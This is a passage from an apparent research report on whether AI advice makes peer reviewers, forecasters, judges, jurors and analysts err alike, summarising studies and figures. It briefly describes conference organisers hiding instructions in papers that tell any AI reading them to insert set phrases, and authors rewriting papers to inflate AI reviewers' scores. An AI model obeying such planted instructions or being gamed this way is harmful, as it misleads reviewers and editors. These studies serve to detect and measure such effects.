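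Advice can also influence judgments that people make later without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified simulated images of tissue with help from a fictitious AI system that made a consistent kind of error, and they repeated the error when they later worked without help. De Rooij and Biskjaer found preliminary signs that people's ideas also stay more alike after they stop using AI, but only a few studies had tested this.

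People can also retain correct things they learn from AI. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people practised maths problems and then solved similar ones without help. Those who had practised with an AI tutor got about 59% right, compared with 42% for those who had practised alone. The test came after only a minute of Tetris, and the autocomplete experiments also measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear how long good or bad influence lasts. If it lasts long enough, checkers who judge a new case without AI could still share errors they picked up from AI on earlier cases.

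## Whether peer reviewers and forecasters have become less independent

There is better data on peer reviewers and forecasters than on most working checkers, because some conferences publish their reviews and forecasting platforms keep dated records of predictions. Reviews of the same paper now have more criticisms in common, and AI is probably part of the reason. The evidence on forecasters is thinner. It shows no detectable spread of AI models' biases in the first months after ChatGPT's launch, but few people had had much chance to absorb them by then.

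### Counting shared criticisms

Two reviewers of the same paper used to make mostly different criticisms. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, cites research from 1990 in which they usually shared none, and a recent study of *Nature*-family journals in which about a quarter of one reviewer's criticisms matched another's. To find out whether this has changed, Gusev analysed about 300,000 reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, and reviews from two similar conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and five groups of journals.

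An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, first read each review separately and listed the problems it raised. A problem was anything the authors could answer with one fix, and praise did not count. The model then compared the lists for each paper and grouped entries that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. Two reviewers who both complain that a paper never compares its method with a particular rival share a criticism. If one wants a test on computer code and the other a test on conversation, they do not, even though both find the experiments too narrow. Gusev then calculated:

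*overlap = number of problems both reviews raise / number of problems in the shorter list*

So if one review lists six problems, another lists nine, and they have one in common, their overlap is one sixth, or about 17%.

| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems listed per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Problems that two reviews share | 0.61 | 1.10 |
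| Distinct problems in three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Each year is the one in which the conference meets, so reviewers wrote the 2027 reviews in autumn 2026. Both columns describe reviews at the discussion stage, before any decisions. For earlier years, Gusev had only the final versions of reviews, which are less comparable, but their overlap was always between 9% and 11%.

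The overlap between reviews of the same paper nearly doubled between 2026 and 2027, though from a low level. In 2026, three reviews of a paper listed an average of 21.6 problems in total, of which 1.7 were repeats. In 2027, they listed 21.9, of which 3.0 were repeats. Authors therefore learned of about 19 distinct problems instead of 20. The share of a third reviewer's points that were new fell from 85% to about 75%.

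In the earlier example, five reviewers with a shared checklist each found twice as many flaws as before, which partly made up for the duplication. The average ICLR review, however, listed only 0.1 more problems than a year earlier. The criticisms may have become more important or more accurate, but Gusev did not assess whether they were right. Repeated criticisms could also mislead an editor into thinking an objection has independent support when both reviewers got it from the same model.

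The subjects of the criticisms have changed too. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of the total in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, while requests for broader experiments rose from 13% to 18% and requests for more rigorous statistics from 2% to 7%. This shift does not explain the recent rise in overlap, because overlap still rose from 11.9% to 21.9% when Gusev left out all criticisms about clarity, novelty and reproducibility.

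Increases elsewhere were smaller. Overlap rose from 8.0% to 9.1% at NeurIPS between 2024 and 2025, and from 8.4% to 11.6% at ICML between 2025 and 2026. Among the journals, it rose by 5.8 percentage points at F1000 and by 2.5 at PLOS between 2019–2023 and 2026, but hardly changed at *BMC Medicine*.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

Gusev used a program, MELD, to flag reviews that contained AI-generated text, and set it strictly enough to flag only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023. At that setting, MELD flagged all 5,000 reviews that AI models had written in full, but only 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished. A flag therefore does not show whether AI supplied the criticisms or only the wording.

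| Pair of ICLR reviews | Share of pairs, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 | Overlap, 2026 | Overlap, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flagged | 32.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| One flagged | 46.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Both flagged | 21.3% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 27.5% |

Comparing the rows of this table probably exaggerates the effect of AI. Some papers have flaws that everybody notices, and those papers may also attract more AI-assisted reviews. Gusev therefore took papers with at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews, and compared flagged pairs with unflagged pairs within each paper. Flagged pairs overlapped more, by 4.5 percentage points in 2026–2027 and 3.0 points in 2024–2025. In the journals, the gap was 5.4 points, measured by a slightly different method.

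Style can explain only part of the gap. The model that groups criticisms may match them more readily when two reviews sound as if the same AI model wrote them. To test this, Gusev had an AI model rewrite pairs of reviews of 600 papers from before 2023 while keeping their content. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9.

Another possibility is that people who write like a machine also tend to make common criticisms, whether or not they use AI. To check this, Gusev flagged the 45% of pre-ChatGPT reviews that had the highest MELD scores. Pairs of these reviews overlapped by 3.3 points less than other pairs in 2020 and by only 0.2 points more in 2023, so the gap seems to be new. This doesn't prove that AI caused the overlap, because a reviewer short of time might both use AI and stop at the most obvious faults.

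Most of the rise came from greater overlap within each kind of review pair, especially where both reviews were flagged. If each kind of pair had kept its 2026 overlap, the growing share of flagged pairs would have raised the average only from 12.0% to about 12.6%. Reviewers may have moved from using AI to polish their text to asking it what was wrong with the paper. Gusev cites some evidence for this from Ghosh and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms that came from the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. The models may also have become more alike, since earlier comparisons found that more accurate models share more errors.

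But overlap also rose among reviews without flags, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Even in papers where no review had a flag, it rose from 10.3% to 14.3%. If overlap had risen only as much across all pairs as it did among unflagged ones, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, although Gusev describes this split as accounting, not an estimate of what AI caused.

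Hidden AI use could explain the rise among unflagged reviews, because detectors would miss criticisms that a reviewer took from a model and reworded. Gusev offers this only as speculation. A change in ICLR's form is another possible explanation. The form asked for "weaknesses" in 2026 and "critical weaknesses" in 2027, which may have steered all reviewers towards the same main faults. Gusev found that a separate field about clarity and novelty raised overlap by about one point in 2023, but did not measure the effect of the newer wording.

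The measurements also have weaknesses. The AI model found nearly all of the criticisms that people had labelled, but no human checked how it grouped criticisms. Gusev instead repeated the work with three other models on a smaller sample. The four estimates of the rise at ICLR ranged from 7.0 to 9.6 points, so the finding does not depend on one model, though all four could make the same mistake. Detectors also give different estimates of how common AI text is. MELD flagged 44.6% of ICLR reviews in 2026 and 62.7% in 2027, while a second program, GigaCheck, flagged about 17% in both years. Flagged pairs overlapped more whichever program Gusev used.

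### Reviews that AI writes in full

The loss of variety is probably greater when a reviewer has AI write the whole review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with the conference's own reviews. On a scale where identical texts score 1, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the conference's reviews. The difference was even clearer in the sections on weaknesses and questions, so it did not come only from similar summaries of the paper.

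The agents also reused the same questions for unrelated papers. One of Claude's stock phrases, "how does the method handle", appeared in reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. Questions that suit almost any paper can still be good, but they are unlikely to reveal a fault specific to one paper.

The difference was much smaller among reviews that people had submitted. Baumann and colleagues used another detector's labels to compare the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that seemed entirely AI-generated with the rest. Similarity between reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 in the AI group and 0.467 in the other. Some reviews in the second group probably had AI help too, which would narrow the gap.

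Similarity scores for whole texts are also a poor measure of shared criticisms. Gusev calculated these scores for ICLR as well, and found that reviews of the same paper had been growing more similar since before ChatGPT. Their similarity then barely changed between 2026 and 2027, while the overlap in their criticisms nearly doubled.

AI reviewers can also share a weakness that authors can exploit. Baumann and colleagues gave a model each of the 60 papers with its AI review and had it rewrite the paper without new experiments, for about 25 cents per paper. Scores from three AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. If all the reviewers on a panel rely on similar models, one rewrite may raise all their scores.

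### What a randomized trial could and could not detect

A randomized trial can separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who use it, which comparisons between flagged and unflagged reviews can't do. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of two policies at ICML 2026. One policy banned AI models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and its background and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organizers randomly assigned 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the looser policy.

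| | Papers moved to the ban | Papers under the looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Standard deviation of papers' average scores | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The organizers also randomly assigned some reviewers to each policy. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, and its clearest effect was slightly longer reviews.

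This result doesn't show that reviewers stayed independent, because the trial did not measure whether reviewers of the same paper agreed with one another or raised the same criticisms. The average score can stay the same while agreement changes. For example, scores of 2, 3 and 5 have the same average as scores of 3, 3 and 4, but only the first panel has a reviewer ready to argue for the paper. Gusev could not supply the missing measurements either, because the public records do not show which policy applied to each review.

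The standard deviations in the table are weak evidence that AI help did not make reviewers of the same paper err together much more often. If it had, their errors would have cancelled less and papers' average scores would have spread further apart, but the averages were slightly closer together under the looser policy. However, a shift toward middling scores could have hidden such a change, and there is some evidence of a shift like this at another conference. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025. For papers with little sign of AI writing, ratings had a standard deviation of 1.55 in AI-assisted reviews and 1.74 in other reviews. Ratings in reviews written entirely by AI were so compressed that they failed to separate good papers from bad ones.

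The trial also compared two rather similar conditions, because the looser policy forbade the uses most likely to make criticisms converge, and many reviewers in both groups broke their policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI. Under the looser policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. About a quarter had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. The policy did not mention checking technical correctness, which 41% had asked AI to do.

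People may under-report breaking a rule, and the survey left out reviewers the organizers had already caught. The organizers caught them by hiding instructions in papers under the ban that told any AI model reading them to include two particular phrases in its output. This caught about 1.5% of the reviews. A text detector suggested far wider AI use. It classed only 48% of reviews by reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, and 35% of reviews by those assigned to the looser policy.

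The trial did not measure overlap, but a difference of 13 percentage points in AI use would probably have had little effect on it. In Gusev's ICML data, pairs of flagged reviews overlapped by 4.0 points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. If AI caused that entire gap, overlap in the trial's two groups of reviewers would have differed by only about half a point. The trial is good evidence that allowing reviewers to polish their writing and look things up with AI has little effect on scores, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they ask a model for its opinion.

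Of the AI tools that reviewers named in the survey, 53% were ChatGPT, 23% Claude and 15% Gemini. If reviewers choose their tools independently and in these proportions, two AI users reviewing the same paper will use the same product more than a third of the time. Most of the AI users believed that AI had improved their reviews, and 57% felt more confident in their evaluations. Kim and colleagues quote a reviewer who may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment."

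### Forecasters in the months after ChatGPT

Forecasts eventually prove right or wrong, so researchers can check whether particular errors have spread. After finding strongly correlated errors in three companies' models, Spiro ran two further tests of whether people on Metaculus had picked up those errors.

In one test, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before that November with its first from February 2023 onwards. The crowd tended to move towards the forecasts that AI models later gave, but this could have happened without any influence from AI. For example, if the crowd moved from 40% to 42% on an event that the models put at 60%, people might have been listening to a model, or they might have read news that made the event more likely.

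Spiro therefore adjusted for the crowd's tendency to move towards the actual outcome, and the apparent influence of AI mostly disappeared. For every 10 percentage points between the crowd's first forecast and the models', the crowd moved an estimated 0.23 points towards the models. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.27 to 0.73, so the data are compatible with no influence and with an influence three times as large as the estimate.

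The test had only 23% power, meaning a 23% chance of detecting a true effect as large as the estimate. Spiro calculates that a reasonable chance would require about 500 questions. The crowd forecast was also a median, which hardly moves if only a minority of forecasters follow a model.

The timing is a more serious problem. February 2023 was only two months after ChatGPT's launch, so few forecasters would have consulted it regularly. Those who did could not have used the models in the study, since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024. The test could detect AI influence only if the much weaker early ChatGPT already leaned the same way as these later models.

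Spiro also found no change in the variance of the crowd's forecasts, but that is variance across different questions. Spiro did not examine how much individual forecasters differed on the same question, which is where a loss of independence would show up.

The other test was whether people had begun to make the same mistakes as the models on the same subjects. The figures below show how much forecasts overestimated the chance of a "yes" on average. Negative numbers are underestimates.

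| Subject | AI models | People, before ChatGPT | People, after ChatGPT | Questions after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 points | +0.1 | +1.7 | 11 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 | 19 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 | 6 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 | 15 |
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 | 8 |

Before ChatGPT, the correlation between people's biases and the models' across the five subjects was 0.87. Afterwards it was −0.28, though it should have risen if people had been absorbing the models' biases. The later figures rest on very few questions, and chance could easily have produced the change, but forecasters may have learned to distrust AI on technology, the subject they knew best. The earlier correlation is only borderline significant, so it weakly supports the view that models learned their biases from people.

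### An experiment with AI assistants

Random assignment tests an assistant's effect on forecasts more directly. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 online participants six numerical questions, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that was instructed to follow the methods of the best human forecasters. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened). A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

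The researchers scaled the errors so they could combine the questions. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, confused many participants and had a large effect on the results, so the table also shows the figures without it.

| Error (lower is better) | Control group | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
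| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group measure, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group measure, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the two assistants improved individual accuracy by 24% and 28%. The group measure did not worsen with the careful assistant in either analysis. Without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant reduced individuals' average error by 29%, but the group measure nearly doubled, as people who worry about shared advisors would expect. When the researchers asked the biased assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, by 13% to 471%, so participants who followed it would have erred in the same direction.

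That evidence is fragile, because the researchers decided to drop the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data. With the question included, the biased assistant seemed to help the group. Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that their data did not consistently support the concern that AI help damages the wisdom of crowds.

It is also unclear what the group measure represents. The paper presents it as the accuracy of each group's median forecast, but its description of the calculation could also mean the median of the individual errors. Under the first reading, the biased assistant made the crowd less accurate while making its members more accurate on average. Under the second, it made the typical person less accurate and improved the average only by preventing wild guesses. Neither version measures the spread of people's forecasts or the correlation between their errors. Although 991 people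 took part, the study had only six collective answers per group to evaluate.

AI models have become better forecasters since early 2023, so people have more reason to consult them. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which GPT-4, released in March 2023, did not significantly outperform a strategy that used no information. Spiro notes that AI bots improved steadily in Metaculus's 2024 and 2025 tournaments, though they still did worse than elite human forecasters. The failure to detect any influence in the months after ChatGPT's launch is therefore weak evidence of how independent forecasters are today.

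## What is known about judges, juries and government analysts

Few studies have directly measured whether AI advice leads judges, jurors and government analysts to more similar judgments, because courts and governments rarely leave records as easy to compare as those of peer reviewers and forecasters. Jurors deliberate in private, intelligence agencies classify their analysts' drafts, and two judges seldom decide the same case separately. Researchers have mostly measured how many judges use AI and whether it makes legal work faster or more accurate.

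### Which tools judges use

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025. 112 judges (22.3%) replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to do so. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Few judges used AI to inform decisions (4.5%) or make them (1.8%).

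| Tool | Supplier | Judges who had used it at work | Weekly or daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research tools | Thomson Reuters | 38.4% | 13.4% |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| CoCounsel | Thomson Reuters | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | Google | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis | 8.1% | 1.8% |

Two of the three most widely used tools come from one company, so judges who use AI will often have the same supplier. But at the rates of use in the survey, they will seldom consult the same tool about the same case. If each member of a three-judge panel were as likely to use Westlaw's AI tools as the judges surveyed, independently of the other members, all three would have tried them on about 6% of panels, and all three would be weekly or daily users on fewer than one panel in 400.

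The survey provides little evidence about panels, because only six appeals judges replied. It may also understate how much AI affects a judge's work. Judges reported that other people in their chambers, such as law clerks, used AI for legal research more often than they did themselves (39.8%), and some didn't know what their staff used.

Some courts are adopting one tool for many judges. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that, according to the start-up Learned Hand, the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states use its AI. The justices of that supreme court decide cases as a panel, so several could consult the same tool about the same appeal. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own model for sentencing, according to *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026).

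The judges Wu interviewed said they did not let AI decide cases, but they used it in other ways that could lead them to make similar errors. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, has AI build a timeline of a case and sometimes asks it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument or questions for the lawyers. Once he has decided a case in an area of law he knows well, he may also have it draft the ruling. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, asks AI which authorities control a subject. If colleagues asked the same tool the same things, they could all miss the same precedent or the same question.

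Ho and Martin found an example of such an omission when they had a model write questions that an appeals panel might ask. The model's questions gave each issue about as much weight as the lawyers' briefs had, whereas judges often use a hearing to ask about what both sides have avoided. In another test, an AI agent analysed public comments on a regulation but retrieved only the top ten results for each search. Its polished memo did not indicate what it might have missed.

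AI research tools can also help a court find things it would otherwise miss. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed federal offices whose heads the president could remove only for cause. A research tool from Stanford found 93% of those heads in under an hour, and at least eight more who plausibly met the criteria. About a decade later, the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection of one of these additional officials, the head of a housing agency. A panel that shared this tool would have had a more complete list than Breyer's chambers produced.

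### How the law could narrow

*Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, argues that AI-assisted judgments could narrow the common law, the law that judges build up through their decisions. Canadian judges are not allowed to delegate decisions to AI, but some have it summarize the facts or the relevant law. As they use more of this text, they gradually become editors rather than authors. If many judges start from similar drafts, their arguments as well as their wording may become more alike, and later judges will rely on those arguments as precedent.

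The columnist accepts that some conformity is good, citing a dissertation that favours more standardized judgments, but objects to conformity that nobody in the legal system chose. In one study the column cites, researchers had ChatGPT write more than 140,000 legal memos and found that it tended to recommend prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal or constitutional violations were clear. Such a bias would push every judge who absorbed it in the same direction.

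The column's evidence that arguments converge comes from studies comparing essays by people with essays by AI models. A judge who edits an AI draft may restore some of the lost variety, so these studies probably overstate the effect on judgments. The columnist also expects much less harm from using AI to check grammar than from using it to draft a decision.

Losing variety would matter because courts use differences between judges to find mistakes. Members of an appeal panel can challenge one another's readings of the law, and a judge who still disagrees can publish a dissent that a later court may adopt. An appeal lets a second court correct the first. In the United States, one federal appeals court's reading of a statute does not bind the others. When two of these courts disagree, the Supreme Court learns that the question is difficult and can see how each reading has worked.

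A shared advisor could weaken all of these checks at once. Suppose a trial judge, an appeal panel and a court in another region all ask the same tool about an ambiguous phrase and adopt its reading. Three courts would appear to have reached the same reading independently, when it came from one source. Later research would draw on their decisions, so the reading could outlast the model that produced it.

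Some judges have asked models what words mean. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, wrote that he had asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Ho and Martin warn that judges who treat such answers as neutral could quietly transfer influence over the law to the companies that build the models.

However, judges who ask the same model will not always get the same answer. Harvard Law School describes research in which Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. The answers changed over time, and they also changed after an irrelevant remark such as "Red is the best color in the world". This variation makes judges' errors less alike, but only by adding noise to the advice. Chen suggests that a reading may reflect ordinary meaning when several models consistently agree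 on it. But models from different companies often share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Experiments with legal decisions

Experiments that compare language models with judges show how judges' decisions might change if they followed AI advice. In *Judge AI* (2026), models deciding a test appeal tended to follow precedent, as law students had, while judges were more influenced by sympathy for the defendant. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a different case, in which damages would be capped if Kansas law applied but not if Nebraska law did. The model reached the legally correct outcome every time, while judges did so 52% of the time.

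At that rate, two randomly chosen judges would disagree about half the time, whereas judges who all followed the model would always agree. That agreement would probably be a gain in the damages case, since sympathy did not explain the judges' departures from the law and many may have been mistakes. In the other case, some judges may have been acting on a view of justice that the model's answer would leave out. Neither comparison shows how far judges would follow the model's advice.

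*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) compared legal review with and without AI. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. In the study, 66 law students checked real debt cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. For half of the comparison, students also saw an AI assistant's recommendations, with quotations from the case file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took 26% less time. They caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right.

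Higher accuracy makes people agree more even if their remaining errors are unrelated. The table shows this for one requirement, which covers the date of the last payment and whether the creditor sued in time. Only the first row comes from the experiment. The others follow from it if every case is equally hard.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is right | 78% | 88% |
| Two reviewers disagree, if their errors are unrelated | 34% | 21% |
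| Both are wrong, if their errors are unrelated | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| Both are wrong, if their errors are identical | 22% | 12% |

A fall in disagreement from 34% to 21% would therefore be no cause for concern. The concern is how often two assisted reviewers make the same mistake. If one were nearly always wrong when the other was, both would be wrong in about 12% of cases, more than twice as often as two unaided reviewers with unrelated errors. Several students in the same group reviewed some of the cases, so the data could help show how often reviewers share mistakes.

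Reviewers working without AI can share errors too. One court had granted all 92 randomly sampled requests for default judgment, although six had defects serious enough to require rejection. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and time pressure could lead all of them to approve too many requests.

Trials of other legal work have also focused on quality. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 improved law students' analysis only slightly and inconsistently, and that where it helped, the weakest students gained most. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that newer tools improved overall performance by nearly 60% in a trial with about 100 students. Grades become more similar when weaker students catch up, but students may still reach different conclusions for different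 reasons.

### One assistant for a country's judges

In the largest experiment with a shared advisor, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to one of three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and training in how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the other 182 took the general course without receiving JudgeGPT.

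Districts where more judges had the assistant and the specific training resolved more cases, about 6% more at a typical level of exposure. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. When another AI model compared judgments from before and after the training, it rated the later one better 59% of the time for judges with the assistant and specific training, and 42% for judges without the assistant.

These are averages, so they could improve whether or not judges became more alike. The appeal rate is also hard to interpret, because litigants may appeal less when decisions are better or when they expect the next judge to think the same way. The assistant answers each question using ten passages from a library of about 129,000 judgments and statutes. Judges who ask similar questions could therefore receive the same few precedents.

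About a fifth of requests were for something close to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little guidance. Nearly 60% were for information about law or procedure. The researchers collected roughly 4,000 judgments from before and after the training. If the citations or reasoning in comparable cases became more alike among judges with the assistant than among those without it, that would be direct evidence of convergence.

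### Advice judges often ignore, and advice that binds

Experience with risk scores, an older kind of shared advisor, suggests that judges may resist an AI advisor's influence. Many US courts use these scores, which draw on facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on the scores and finds at most modest effects on decisions. In the first randomized field trial, judges followed the scores' recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the scores. In Virginia, the influence of such recommendations declined over time.

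Chatbots might have more influence, because a risk score gives a number for one question, while a chatbot can supply reasons and a draft.

Courts can also make judges conform without persuading them. The Diplomat (2019) reported that many Chinese courts were developing systems to show judges the outcomes of similar cases, and that some had tried to build systems that alert a judge's superiors when a judgment differs significantly from those outcomes. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) argues that China's court reforms increasingly put uniformity and control ahead of judges' discretion. A judge who fears such an alert may issue the expected judgment while privately disagreeing, so more uniform judgments would not prove that judges had come to think alike.

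### What court records could show

Courts that publish their judgments already have much of the data needed to look for convergence. A reader of the Slaw column proposes tracking whether judges cite a shrinking set of authorities and whether they word judgments in comparable cases more and more alike. Citations would be the better measure, since AI can make wording uniform without changing the legal reasoning.

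Other methods measure whether judges decide alike. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that models built to predict one judge's decisions made many more errors when tested on those of some colleagues. If the gap in errors shrank after a court adopted a shared tool, the judges' decision rules would have moved closer together. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a related score, the average disagreement between "virtual judges", which are models that stand in for real ones.

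Dissents, reversals on appeal and conflicts between courts are also worth counting, but all three can fall for other reasons. For example, asylum decisions in the United States became much more uniform while the government was replacing many of the judges. A stronger test would compare courts that adopted a tool with similar courts that had not yet adopted it.

### Juries

Jurors must decide cases based on the evidence admitted at trial and the judge's instructions about the law. This lets both sides know what the jury has heard and respond to it. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) points out that no lawyer can cross-examine a chatbot, and that its answer may rest on the wrong state's law or an invented statute. Unlike an ordinary web page, the answer may also sound like authoritative legal advice.

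In June 2026, a judge in Georgia halted jury selection and postponed a murder trial because a prospective juror had used ChatGPT. Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that the court clerk told the judge the person had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the information with other prospective jurors. The judge held the person in contempt and released everyone else in the group. The trial began on 11 November, according to WSB-TV's *911 call, McDonald’s bag and a Swiffer* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Dallas woman convicted of killing husband after suicide claim* (2026) reports that a new jury convicted the defendant of felony murder and aggravated assault on 24 November.

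The court could act because the prospective juror told other people. When one juror shares a chatbot's answer, the others know where it came from. They can treat it as a single opinion, argue with it or report it, although it may still influence them all.

If twelve jurors privately ask the same model, nobody has anything to report, because each seems to have formed a personal view that the other eleven happen to share. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and each juror is right 70% of the time. If the jurors' errors were unrelated, the chance that a unanimous first vote was wrong would be about one in 26,000. If all twelve were repeating one model's answer, and the model was right 70% of the time, the chance would be three in ten. Requiring unanimity would then give little protection, because no juror would object. In practice, jurors who phrased their questions differently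 might get different answers.

Courts already forbid outside research, but general warnings about the internet may not make jurors think of chatbots. National Law Review advises lawyers to request instructions that prohibit generative AI by name, and to ask prospective jurors whether they use it. It found no report of a civil verdict overturned because a juror used AI, though such use is hard to detect. Explicit rules don't guarantee compliance, since more than a fifth of the peer reviewers under ICML's ban admitted to using AI.

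Real jury deliberations are mostly secret, so the best evidence would come from mock trials. Researchers could let jurors consult a model privately on some juries, let one juror share the model's answer on others, and give the rest no access. If they planted a mistake in the answer and recorded every juror's vote before deliberation, they could count how many jurors adopted the mistake and how often anyone challenged it. Anonymous surveys after real trials could show how common it is for jurors to consult a model privately.

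### Analysts, officials and financial firms

There is even less public evidence about government analysts, but an older failure, which did not involve AI, shows why their independence matters. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, which gave policymakers a competing assessment to read. After the invasion, inspectors found no such programme.

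If every agency had used the same assistant to summarize the raw reports, the dissenting analysts might have started from the same summary as everyone else. To look for this effect, agencies could record each office's assessment before the offices confer, with a probability for each forecast. They could then check whether offices that share an assistant are wrong on the same forecasts more often than offices that don't. Counting published dissents would be less informative, since better evidence might also make analysts agree more.

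In ministries, several officials often comment on a proposal before a minister decides. Their first drafts would show whether officials who used the same assistant listed the same options and missed the same objections. The final advice would not show this, because officials normally settle their differences before sending it.

Central banks publish more about their policymakers' individual views. The US Federal Reserve, for example, releases each policymaker's interest-rate projections four times a year, without names. If the range of projections narrowed, the cause could be shared advice or an economy that had become easier to predict. To tell which, researchers would have to compare policymakers who used the same AI model with others at the same meeting.

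Financial regulators worry about herding, in which many firms buy or sell the same assets at the same time. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that if many firms used the same models and data, their trading, lending and pricing could become more correlated. This could deepen a crisis if many firms tried to sell at once.

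It is hard to tell whether a shared model caused firms to trade alike, because they also read the same news. Model updates could help separate these causes. If firms that rely on a model change their positions in the same direction just after its supplier updates it, while similar firms that use other models do not, news alone is an unlikely explanation. Regulators would need to know which models firms use for which decisions, and when each version came into use. Courts and ministries could apply the same test if they kept such records.

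## When better individual accuracy makes up for lost diversity

Even if such records showed that checkers had begun to make the same errors, an institution might accept this if each checker were right more often. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the advisor's accuracy, how often checkers follow it, the number of checkers, and the rule the institution uses to combine their judgments. A small model shows how these factors interact.

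Eleven checkers answer yes-or-no questions and decide by majority vote. Each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, so by Condorcet's reasoning the majority is right 92.2% of the time. The checkers then get a shared advisor that is right 90% of the time. On each question, every checker independently adopts the advisor's answer with probability one half, and otherwise judges alone.

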